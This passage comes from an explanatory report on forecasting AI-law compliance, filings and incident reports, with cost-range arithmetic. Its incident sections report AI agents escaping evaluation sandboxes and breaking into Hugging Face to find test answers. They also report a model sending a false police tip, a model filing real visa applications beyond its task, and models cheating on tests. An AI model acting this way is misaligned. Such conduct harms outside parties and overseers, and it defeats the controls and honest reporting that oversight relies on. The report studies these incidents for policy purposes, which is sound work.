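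The search found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with job openings in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The 95% of employers with no posted audit may not all have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes*, a law firm's note to employers, explains that companies can properly say the law doesn't cover them if human managers play the predominant role. An employer with no posted audit may use no such tool, may still be looking for an auditor, may have put the audit where the students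 didn't find it, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many don't, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty.

The compliance rate depends heavily on how many employers the law covers. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. If the same share of all 391 employers believed that, about 45 would consider themselves covered, and the 18 with audits would make the compliance rate 40%. If half of the 391 actually used covered tools, the rate would be 9%. The replies also revealed two audits that the students had missed.

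The city's own checks left compliance uncertain. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's Comptroller audited the enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department also relied on complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it, so it could learn very little about compliance from receiving few complaints.

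Uptake also changes over time, so a forecast needs to specify a date. *Null Compliance* found 19 audit reports one month after the law took effect, including five from software vendors that the law didn't cover. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 reports by November 2024. The two searches used different methods, so the growth rate is uncertain.

### Posting a document and changing conduct

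One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for New York City jobs in order to comply. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that other employers had also backed away from the tools, although the city wasn't enforcing the law. These employers changed their hiring but had no audit to post, so a count of posted audits doesn't distinguish them from employers that ignored the law.

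An employer can also post an audit without changing anything, because the law sets no limit on the bias an audit may show. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below that level. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said many tools on the market fall below it, and some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. So the published audits are probably the favourable ones, and more audits online wouldn't prove that hiring had become fairer.

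A forecaster should give separate figures for formal compliance, meaning that the required document exists, and for compliance that changes what a company does. Paperwork costs depend on formal compliance, but most of a rule's safety benefit depends on companies changing what they do.

### Who has signed, published and registered

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the AI Act. By August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Three of the five leading developers whose hardware Epoch AI tracks had signed in full, one had signed in part and one had not signed.

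Meta's lobbying gave a clue to whether it would sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems, lobbied against California's SB 1047 and opposed New York's RAISE Act through trade groups. xAI had taken no public position on the AI Act. Five companies are too few to show how well lobbying predicts signing, but a forecaster can quickly check the lobbying record of every company on the list.

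Meta still has to meet the AI Act's requirements and must show in some other way that it does. Companies that sign the code must also give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

California has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026. The news site TensorFeed reports that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and that OpenAI followed with a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Both companies kept their older voluntary policies. OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework may have met the requirement until May, but someone who searched for new documents in February would have recorded OpenAI's as missing.

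California holds a large developer to the framework it publishes under the law, so the developer has a reason to promise little there and put its more ambitious plans in a voluntary policy, which it can revise at any time. If developers do this, they could all publish frameworks on time without improving their safety work.

Outsiders can't count everything that developers file. According to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, a page from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), developers send incident reports and summaries of internal risks through a confidential portal. The public can look for frameworks and model reports, but has to rely on the state to learn whether the summaries arrived.

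The quality of the published frameworks is even harder to judge. Singer and colleagues list the right level of detail among the choices California faces in implementing the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify that developers keep their commitments. The state government seems to share some of that concern. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. This is a criticism of self-set standards in general and doesn't rate any particular developer's framework.

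New York opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026) notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names a company that has to register. Press reports such as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) name OpenAI and Anthropic, the obvious candidates. Companies near the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP will be harder to judge. If one is missing from the register in January, it may have missed the deadline, or its models may fall below the threshold. Outsiders often can't tell which, because several leading developers no longer disclose enough about their training runs.

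### Why a developer might comply

A company that cared only about money would compare the cost of a duty with the expected penalty, the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator imposes it. It might therefore comply with one duty in a law but not another. The newcomer in the earlier hypothetical law would spend $600,000 on a framework and an extra $1.5 million a year on tests. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, according to EconoTimes.

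If a missing framework carried a 90% chance of the full fine, the expected penalty would be $900,000, and publishing would be cheaper. Skipped tests are much harder to notice, so suppose they carried a 10% chance. If the newcomer published a framework that promised tests and then didn't run them, it would save $1.5 million and face an expected penalty of $100,000, or $300,000 at the $3 million maximum for later violations. On money alone, it would publish the framework and skip the tests.

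The EU's fines are much larger, at up to 3% of worldwide revenue for providers of general-purpose models, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. If that company faced a 10% chance of the full fine, its expected penalty would be $30 million, and the tests would easily be worth running.

Under New York City's hiring law, fines range from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, so a single violation that lasted all year could cost at most $547,500. If an employer had a 2% chance of paying that, the expected penalty would be about $11,000. Posting an unfavourable audit could also help someone bring a discrimination case, so the employer's lawyers may conclude that not posting it is less risky.

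The chance of detecting violations in California depends partly on insiders. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Winshell reports that late amendments narrowed who the law protects (*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, 2025). New York may be better at finding violations in published documents, because a new research centre at SUNY Binghamton will help the state review developers' frameworks.

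Large developers published safety frameworks before any law required them, so fines can't explain why they did it. Some of their customers, employees and investors care about safety, and a developer that openly ignored a fairly light law would strengthen the case for a heavier one. Frontier developers are also few and well known, which makes them easy to check. A journalist can look through seven companies' websites in a day, whereas the search of 391 employers took 155 students more than two weeks. This pressure should make publication of frameworks nearly universal among the leading developers, but it has much less effect on work that outsiders can't see.

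Overlapping laws also make filing more likely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that New York and California require identical frameworks and model reports. A developer that has prepared them for California saves almost nothing by withholding them from New York.

### Ways around a rule

Some companies will obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls this "avoision", a mixture of avoidance and evasion, and describes three ways to do it under the EU's AI Act, each illustrated with an example from another field.

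A company can move its product outside the law's scope. After the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that didn't legally count as genetically modified. Another option is to claim an exemption, as Japan did when it killed about 330 whales a year under an exception for scientific research. A company can also choose a more convenient category. In 2001, Chrysler designed a car that counted as a light truck under American environmental rules. It imported the vehicles as passenger cars to avoid a tax on trucks, then removed the rear seats so they counted as trucks again.

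The AI equivalent of changing a product's scope might be having a person approve each output of an automated system so the company can argue that the system isn't autonomous. The person may approve nearly everything, leaving the risk largely unchanged. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision under the AI Act so far, so this is still a forecast, though a plausible one. They also base their estimate of the incentive partly on the 17% and €400,000 cost figures from 2021, which overstate what many companies would save.

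The largest developers can't easily get below a compute threshold, because they would have to give up the extra training that makes their best models competitive. A company just above the threshold could get below it more easily. To avoid New York's law, a company would have to withdraw its models from New York as well as move to another state, because the law also covers models deployed or operating there.

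Companies sometimes keep models out of a market. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard, Vereschak, Gibbs and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where companies released new models there late or not at all. Regulation is only one possible reason for a delay. If a company withdraws all its models, the forecaster should subtract it from the number of companies covered rather than count it as non-compliant, and should include the loss to customers in the rule's indirect costs.

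### A forecast in four steps

Estimating a single compliance rate hides which part of the forecast is weak. It is better to estimate coverage, awareness, filing and quality separately and then multiply:

**adequate filings = number covered × share that know and accept it × share of those that file × share of filings that are adequate**

Each share applies only to the companies that passed the previous step. The table applies the formula to the frameworks due from large developers in New York and to an invented hiring law that covers 1,000 employers.

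| Step | New York frameworks | Invented hiring law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | 7 | 1,000 |
| Know about the rule and accept that it applies | 97% | 40% |
| File on time | 95% | 60% |
| **Expected filings** | **6.5** | **240** |
| Filing is adequate | 60% | 50% |
| **Expected adequate filings** | **3.9** | **120** |

The figure of seven developers comes from the earlier estimate based on model counts. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives a similar range for California, about five to eight companies, but it also says that no model meets the threshold, so it adds little confidence in the estimate. The 97% and 95% are judgements. All seven companies have lawyers who follow these laws, and the main risk at the second step is that a developer disputes how much compute its model used. The 60% is a guess because there is no agreed standard for an adequate framework. For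 the hiring law, the 50% is loosely based on the 17 potential problems the Comptroller found in 32 audits, and the other shares are guesses that allow for employers' freedom to exempt themselves.

Assuming full compliance would overestimate the number of New York filings by only 9%, but for the hiring law it would make the forecast more than four times too high. Both forecasts would be much higher than the number of adequate filings. The total number of filings is the right basis for estimating the cost of writing and submitting documents. Estimates of the cost of the underlying tests and security work, or of the resulting safety benefits, should start from the number of adequate filings and add something for companies that do part of the work.

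A forecast of 6.5 filings from seven companies is more useful when broken down into whole-number outcomes. If each developer has a 92% chance of filing and decides independently, there is a 56% chance that all seven file, a 34% chance that six do and a 10% chance that five or fewer do. The decisions aren't fully independent, because a court order or an act of Congress suspending the law could stop all seven filings at once. A forecaster should estimate the probability of that separately.

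A forecaster using this formula can easily account for acceptance twice if the count of covered companies came from asking companies whether the rule applies to them. The formula also leaves out companies that file without having to, such as cautious firms just below a threshold. Their filings add to the regulator's workload and can hide missing filings from covered companies. For example, if five of seven covered companies file along with two volunteers, the total of seven looks like full compliance.

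Later regulations may also change how many developers comply. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the state's new oversight office can issue regulations. Clear instructions on how to count training compute would make it harder for developers to exempt themselves, and a required template would make poor frameworks easier to spot.

The forecaster should write down what counts as adequate before reading any filings. For a safety framework, the test might be whether it names the results that would stop a release and the person who would decide. Otherwise, two reviewers of the same frameworks could disagree as widely as the city and the state did over the same 32 audits.

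## Forecasting the number of incident reports

Every large developer must produce a safety framework by a known date, but it must file an incident report only if something goes wrong. A regulator that expects five reports a year can add the work to someone's existing job, while one that expects five hundred needs a team, a database and a way to pick out the serious cases. The number also affects what a regulator can learn, because it won't see a pattern in two reports a year and may miss one among thousands of trivial reports.

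An event has to pass through several stages before it becomes a report:

**reports = events × share noticed × share that meet the legal definition × share filed**

Suppose AI models seriously overstep their instructions 40 times a year, developers notice 80% of these events, and they file 90% of the reports they owe. If the legal definition covers 2% of the events, the regulator can expect about 0.6 reports a year. If it covers 40%, the number is about 12, and if it covers all of them, about 29. These figures are invented, but the choice of definition can change the number of reports this much.

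Developers can take a long time to notice an event. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model being tested at Anthropic that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A reporting period that runs from discovery wouldn't have started until September, so a forecaster should count reports by the year of discovery, not the year of the event. Developers may never notice some events involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore argues that reporting duties should extend to the companies that deploy such models.

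### Forecasts and outcomes for older reporting duties

The largest recent forecast of this kind is for a US rule on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Congress ordered the rule in 2022, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed it in 2024. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* gives CISA's estimate that the rule would affect 316,244 organizations. In its proposal, CISA also forecast 210,525 reports through 2033, at a cost of $1.4 billion to industry and $1.2 billion to the federal government. If reporting had begun in 2026, that would be about 26,000 reports a year, or one from each organization every 12 years. The federal cost would be about $5,700 per report, including setting up the system.

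Nobody can check these figures yet. The final rule was due in the autumn of 2025 (*CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). CISA postponed public meetings on it from the spring of 2026 to June because its parent department ran out of funding (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules*, 2026). The rule was still unfinished in early September, when Fein, Skeath and Leslie expected changes to important parts of it (*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). A narrower final rule would make the 2024 forecast too high even if CISA had estimated the number of attacks correctly.

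The SEC's forecast for its cyber incident rule can be compared with the actual number of filings. Since December 2023, a public company has had to disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. In its paperwork estimate, the SEC assumed about 200 of these filings a year. Law firms that tracked the filings counted only a few dozen companies in the first year, and some of those were voluntarily disclosing incidents that they had not found material. The forecast was therefore several times too high. Companies may have suffered fewer serious attacks than the SEC expected, or they may have reported fewer of them, since each company decides for itself what is material and the deadline doesn't start until it has decided.

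By contrast, reports of data breaches rose when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, requiring organizations to tell a regulator about most breaches of personal data within 72 hours. In Britain, then still an EU member, the Information Commissioner's Office received 13,840 reports in the year to March 2019, up from 3,311 the year before. Breaches can't have quadrupled in a year, so most of the increase must have come from organizations reporting breaches they would previously have kept to themselves. Many were also reporting out of caution, as the office later said that more than four in five of the cases it had closed needed no action from the organization.

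The same legal definition can produce very different numbers of reports in different countries. The law firm DLA Piper counted about 15,400 breach reports in the Netherlands in the regulation's first eight months, and about 1,300 in France, which has almost four times as many people. A forecast for the Netherlands based on the French per-person rate would have been too low by a factor of more than 40. Dutch organizations had been required to report breaches under national law since 2016 and were used to filing.

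Reports could also surge long after a reporting duty has become routine. Suppose a regulator normally receives 200 breach reports a month, and a cheap new hacking tool pushes the number to 1,600. An office staffed for the usual workload would receive eight months' worth of reports in one month.

### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the three laws define the term identically. It has four categories:

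1. harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
2. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
3. theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

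Under the first three categories, a developer must report an incident only if someone was harmed. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the third category. Arnold and Llerena want laws to cover theft and loss of control even when no harm results.

The term "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model and sets a reporting deadline for each kind of incident.

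| Rule | What developers report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | First report in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach |

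The deadline probably has less effect on the number of reports than the definition does. A short deadline can still raise the count slightly, because a developer with 72 hours may file before working out whether the law applies. British organizations were often similarly unsure whether they had to report data breaches. In September 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach helpline, and roughly a third of the callers decided after talking to staff that they had nothing to report.

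Uncertainty about what to count can cause larger errors. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form but submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real website, some in May and some in August. A developer could treat that as one incident, two or 20. California also lets developers file amended reports, so the number of documents can exceed the number of incidents.

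### Testing the definitions on the incidents of 2026

The first big test came in July, when OpenAI was internally evaluating its models' hacking abilities with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models left their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to find the answers to the evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own evaluation. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar breakouts.

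Only the fourth category could apply to the July incident, because nobody was physically hurt and the financial damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena examine its three conditions. One is deception, and the models may have deceived OpenAI or may just have used every available means to solve the task. Another excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to bring out. KQED takes this to exclude the whole incident, but Arnold and Llerena argue more convincingly that OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. If each condition independently had an even chance of being met, only one incident in eight would qualify.

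An official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, was firmer, saying at a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the law didn't cover the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta either, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. By November the California governor's office was referring to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. These incidents seem to have led to few or no reports required by the state law.

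Other definitions would have covered more incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amendment, requested by OpenAI in August, that would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. In October, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance with a much broader term, "control incident". Hoefer explains that this covers any significant action an AI agent takes without instruction that compromises human oversight or its operator's limits on the task, even if nobody outside the company is affected.

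| Incident | State laws | OpenAI's proposed wording | Federal "control incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | No, according to California | Yes | Yes |
| Visa applications on a live government site | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Probably |
| False tip to the police | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Probably |

The verdicts in the last two rows are judgements based on published accounts, not official rulings. Under the EU's code, the break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach that a signatory would have to report within five days. But the AI Act applies to models on the European market, and Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, notes that most of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. A developer could argue that the Act does not cover such a model.

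There is a case for defining reportable incidents narrowly. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Most of the data breach reports that British regulators received needed no follow-up, which also supports a narrow definition. But a great many British organizations hold personal data, while the state laws probably cover fewer than a dozen large developers. One or two competent people could have read all the reports even if every one of the governor's "dozens" of incidents had led to one.

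Near misses could produce far more reports. The federal guidance also defines a "control near-miss", an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If each attempt counted as a near miss, a single developer might have thousands a year, and the regulator would then need to accept summaries instead of separate reports.

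The definition of a reportable incident could easily change during the forecast period. In November, a report for Governor Newsom recommended that California expand incident reporting. As with compute thresholds, a forecaster should estimate the probability of that change separately. The forecaster should also predict the number of reports separately for each definition, because an average of 0.6 and 12 reports would be a poor estimate under either one.

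### What is public about the reports so far

California has required incident reports since January 2026, but no official count is public. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and New York will exempt its own reports too. In August the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. Her remark was about the whole law, but it suggests that even the legislators responsible for it had little information.

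The first official figures should come from a summary that the Office of Emergency Services must produce each year from 1 January 2027. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the summary to contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents the office has reviewed. With so few developers, readers might guess who filed a report from very little detail, so the summary could be brief.

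Several features of the statute could make the published number misleading. Members of the public can submit reports through the same portal as developers, and the office may review those too. If 200 worried users and one developer submitted reports, the total of 201 would be a poor measure of incidents involving frontier models. Developers send the urgent 24-hour notice to an appropriate authority, such as the police, so it may not appear in the office's figures. The office may also designate a federal reporting standard as equivalent to California's, and a developer that chooses to follow that standard no longer has to report to the state. The White House is now designing a process for developers to report incidents to federal officials. If California accepted it as equivalent, the state's count could drop to zero while developers continued to report incidents to the federal government.

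The reports may also contain little that helps prevent the next incident. California asks for the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Writing this takes little time compared with investigating the incident. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence a developer must keep.

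### A forecast for ten developers

Suppose a law covers ten developers and each has an average of 0.5 reportable events a year. The expected number of reports is 10 × 0.5 = 5, if developers notice and report every event. The actual number will vary by chance. If events happen independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k reports is:

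**P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!**

Here λ is the expected number, 5, and e is about 2.718. The formula gives a 0.7% chance of no reports and a 17.5% chance of exactly five. A 90% range runs from 2 to 9, though it contains about 93% of outcomes because the count must be a whole number. So even a forecaster who knew the rate exactly should not be surprised if reports double from four one year to eight the next.

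Nobody knows the rate for AI incidents. If it is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.4 or 1.0 events per developer, the average is still 0.5 and the expected total is still five, but the range of likely totals is much wider.

| Rate per developer | Expected reports | 90% range | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.5 | 5 | 2 to 9 | 0.7% |
| Equally likely to be 0.1, 0.4 or 1.0 | 5 | 0 to 13 | 13% |

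A forecaster who gives only the expected number hides the difference between these two rows. The upper end matters more to a regulator than the average, because staff have to be available in a bad year. The formula also assumes that one incident doesn't make another more likely, but several developers may use the same software tools and test their models in similar ways, so one flaw could lead to reports from all of them in the same week. In July and August, one company's disclosure also prompted others to look, and Matias and Zhang note that developers then found incidents at other firms that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed. Clusters like this make both very quiet and very busy years more common than the Poisson formula implies.

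The rate of 0.5 is also probably far too high for the current state laws, given how California has interpreted its definition. Judging from one year of disclosed incidents, 0.05 reports per developer per year seems more reasonable. For the seven or so large developers that these laws probably cover, that gives an expected 0.35 reports a year and a 70% chance of none. A more cautious forecast would allow for up to three or four reports a year, since a developer's lawyers may report a doubtful case, particularly after California's attorney general opened an investigation into the July incident.

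### What a low count can mean

If California's first summary shows no reports from developers, that number alone won't be enough to tell whether the law prevented incidents, as supporters may say, or was useless, as critics may. In the earlier example of ten developers with five expected reports, better safety work that prevented 90% of the events would cut the expected number to 0.5, with a 61% chance of no reports. Those figures would be the same if the definition excluded 90% of the events, or if developers filed only one report in ten.

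Developers have reasons not to report incidents. Hoefer points out that a candid report can show what the company knew and when, which helps regulators, prosecutors and anyone suing the company. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. When OpenAI disclosed the July incident, KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others didn't prove they had no similar events. Meta's disclosure came soon afterwards.

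The narrow definition is the best-supported explanation for California in 2026. Developers made many of the incidents public, and the state said that the most prominent one didn't qualify. But a developer may also have failed to report a qualifying incident.

Regulators could make a low count more informative by requiring developers with no reportable incidents to say so each year, or by requiring all developers to list the borderline cases they decided not to report. A developer might file no reports because it forgot to check, but it would take a legal risk by signing a false statement. California's penalties already cover false or misleading statements, according to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements*.

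The state can also compare the reports with incidents it hears about from other sources, such as victims, employees and security researchers. If those sources reveal ten reportable incidents in a year and developers had already reported six, the filing rate is probably around 60%. This estimate would be too high if developers mostly report incidents they expect to become public anyway. Only officials can make this comparison, because the reports are confidential.

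## Combining the parts into a range and checking it later

A legislator or budget office usually wants a single total with a range that reflects its uncertainty. Suppose a law requires developers to test each new model for dangerous abilities. A forecaster expects the law to cover 8 developers (90% range 5 to 13) and to raise each one's annual spending by $3 million (90% range $0.6 million to $15 million). The earlier methods for counting developers and pricing tests could easily produce estimates this uncertain. Suppose also, for now, that every covered developer complies.

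### Multiplying two uncertain numbers

The central estimate of the total is 8 × $3 million = $24 million. Multiplying the two low figures together and the two high figures together gives a range of $3 million to $195 million, which is too wide because both inputs would have to be extreme in the same direction at once for the total to reach either end.

Both input ranges are symmetric as ratios, though not in dollars or numbers of developers. The cost per developer could be five times lower or higher than $3 million, and the number of developers could be about 1.6 times lower or higher than 8. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, has this shape. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the spread of the total is easy to calculate if the two inputs are independent.

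1. **Measure the spread of each input.** A 90% range on a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the spread is ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29. This gives 0.29 for the number of developers and 0.98 for the cost of each.
2. **Combine the spreads.** Square them, add the squares and take the square root: √(0.29² + 0.98²) = 1.02.
3. **Turn the result back into a range.** The low and high ends of a 90% range are 1.645 standard deviations from the middle, and e^(1.645 × 1.02) is about 5.36. Dividing and multiplying $24 million by 5.36 gives a range of roughly $4.5 million to $129 million.
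4. **Calculate the average.** For a lognormal distribution, this is the median multiplied by e^(spread² ÷ 2), or about $40 million.

A government that has to pay the bill should budget the average, although the cost would be lower about 70% of the time.

The formula allows impossible outcomes such as 7.4 developers, but this does no harm here. If the law covered only two or three companies, the forecaster should list the possible whole numbers and give each a probability.

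### What makes the range wide

The table shows how the total changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Median | Average | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | $24 million | $40 million | $4.5 million to $129 million |
| Exactly 8 developers | $24 million | $39 million | $4.8 million to $120 million |
| Exactly $3 million each | $24 million | $25 million | $15 million to $39 million |
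| Inputs tend to rise together (correlation +0.5) | $24 million | $47 million | $3.6 million to $160 million |
| Inputs tend to move in opposite directions (correlation −0.5) | $24 million | $35 million | $5.7 million to $100 million |
| Three in four developers comply | $18 million | $30 million | $3.4 million to $96 million |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the cost per developer, which accounts for 92% of the variance on the logarithmic scale. Even a perfect count of developers would barely narrow the range, so a forecaster with an extra week would do better to spend it getting real testing bills from two or three developers. With many pollution rules, by contrast, officials often misjudged the number of plants or the amount of cleanup. The number of frontier developers is easier to estimate because analysts can name most of the candidates.

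The number of covered companies and the cost per company may also be related. If the regulator interprets the law broadly, it may cover more companies and also require more tests from each. More covered companies could also bid up the price of scarce outside testers. Both effects would widen the range. With a perfect positive correlation, it would run from $3 million to $195 million, which comes from multiplying the two low ends together and the two high ends together. But if the extra companies are mostly small ones with few models, a higher count would come with a lower average cost, which would narrow the range.

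If the forecaster knows the compliance rate and non-compliant developers spend nothing, partial compliance lowers both ends of the range by the same proportion. In practice, some developers would run half the tests and still spend some money. Compliance may also drop when testing turns out to be expensive. If half the developers skipped testing in the case where full compliance would cost $129 million, the total would be about $64 million.

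A forecast should state the chance that the law never takes effect separately from the cost range. If the 90% range included a 20% chance that Congress overrides the law, it would run from zero to about $115 million. It would be more informative to say that there is a 20% chance of no cost and that the range is otherwise $4.5 million to $129 million.

### Adjusting for interests and amendments

The ends of an input range deserve the most suspicion, because one unsupported figure there can greatly change the total. Suppose the $15 million high end came from a trade group opposed to the law, and developers' invoices support only $6 million. The median total falls from $24 million to $15 million, and the top of its range falls from $129 million to $53 million. If instead the $0.6 million low end came from campaigners for the law and should have been $1.5 million, the median rises to $38 million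 and the top of the range hardly changes.

Gibson and Kenche (2023), in *Are regulations achieving their objectives?*, warn of inflated industry claims and of official assessments that leave out some costs. Gibson chairs the Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinizes the evidence behind British regulations. Officials have little incentive to look for missing costs because, as Kingman and Vadera (2026) point out in *Taming Leviathan*, the costs of regulation fall outside government departments' own spending budgets.

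A forecaster should find out which input the interested party supplied, look for records or a figure from someone with the opposite interest, and recalculate the total instead of discounting it. If there is no other evidence, the forecaster can keep the central figure, widen the range and name the source.

Each amended version of a law needs a new calculation. For example, a cost estimate for California's SB 1047 should not be reused for SB 53, which left out some of SB 1047's requirements. According to the law firm ZwillGen, these include safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

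Suppose outside testing accounts for a third of each developer's cost under the hypothetical law, and there is a 50% chance that legislators will remove the testing requirement. The median would be $24 million with the requirement and $16 million without it. The forecaster should report both figures with their probabilities.

Forecasters also need to check who can change the law later. An earlier version of SB 53 gave California's attorney general power to make rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In the final version, the Department of Technology makes recommendations to the legislature instead. That makes a sudden change less likely and gives forecasters a public document to watch for.

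### Allowing for AI's pace

Most forecasts about AI itself have underestimated its progress. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts in October. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

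In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and they reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

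Not every forecast was too low. Todd's median forecast for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may be too high. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So a forecaster can't just assume faster change in every input.

Faster AI progress makes a count of the large developers covered by a safety law more likely to be too low, because their revenue grows faster and they cross a $500 million threshold sooner. Testing costs could go either way, because more capable agents need longer tests but AI can also do some of the testing work. Todd's results therefore justify a wider range for the cost per developer but not a higher central estimate.

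The range should also be wider for forecasts further ahead. Suppose that each year's change in testing costs has a 90% range from halving to doubling, independently of other years. The hypothetical law's range of $4.5 million to $129 million would grow to $3.9 million to $148 million one year further ahead and $3 million to $189 million three years further ahead. The forecast would be further off if the yearly errors were all in the same direction. For example, if costs rose by an unforeseen 50% a year, the median would rise from $24 million to $81 million in three years.

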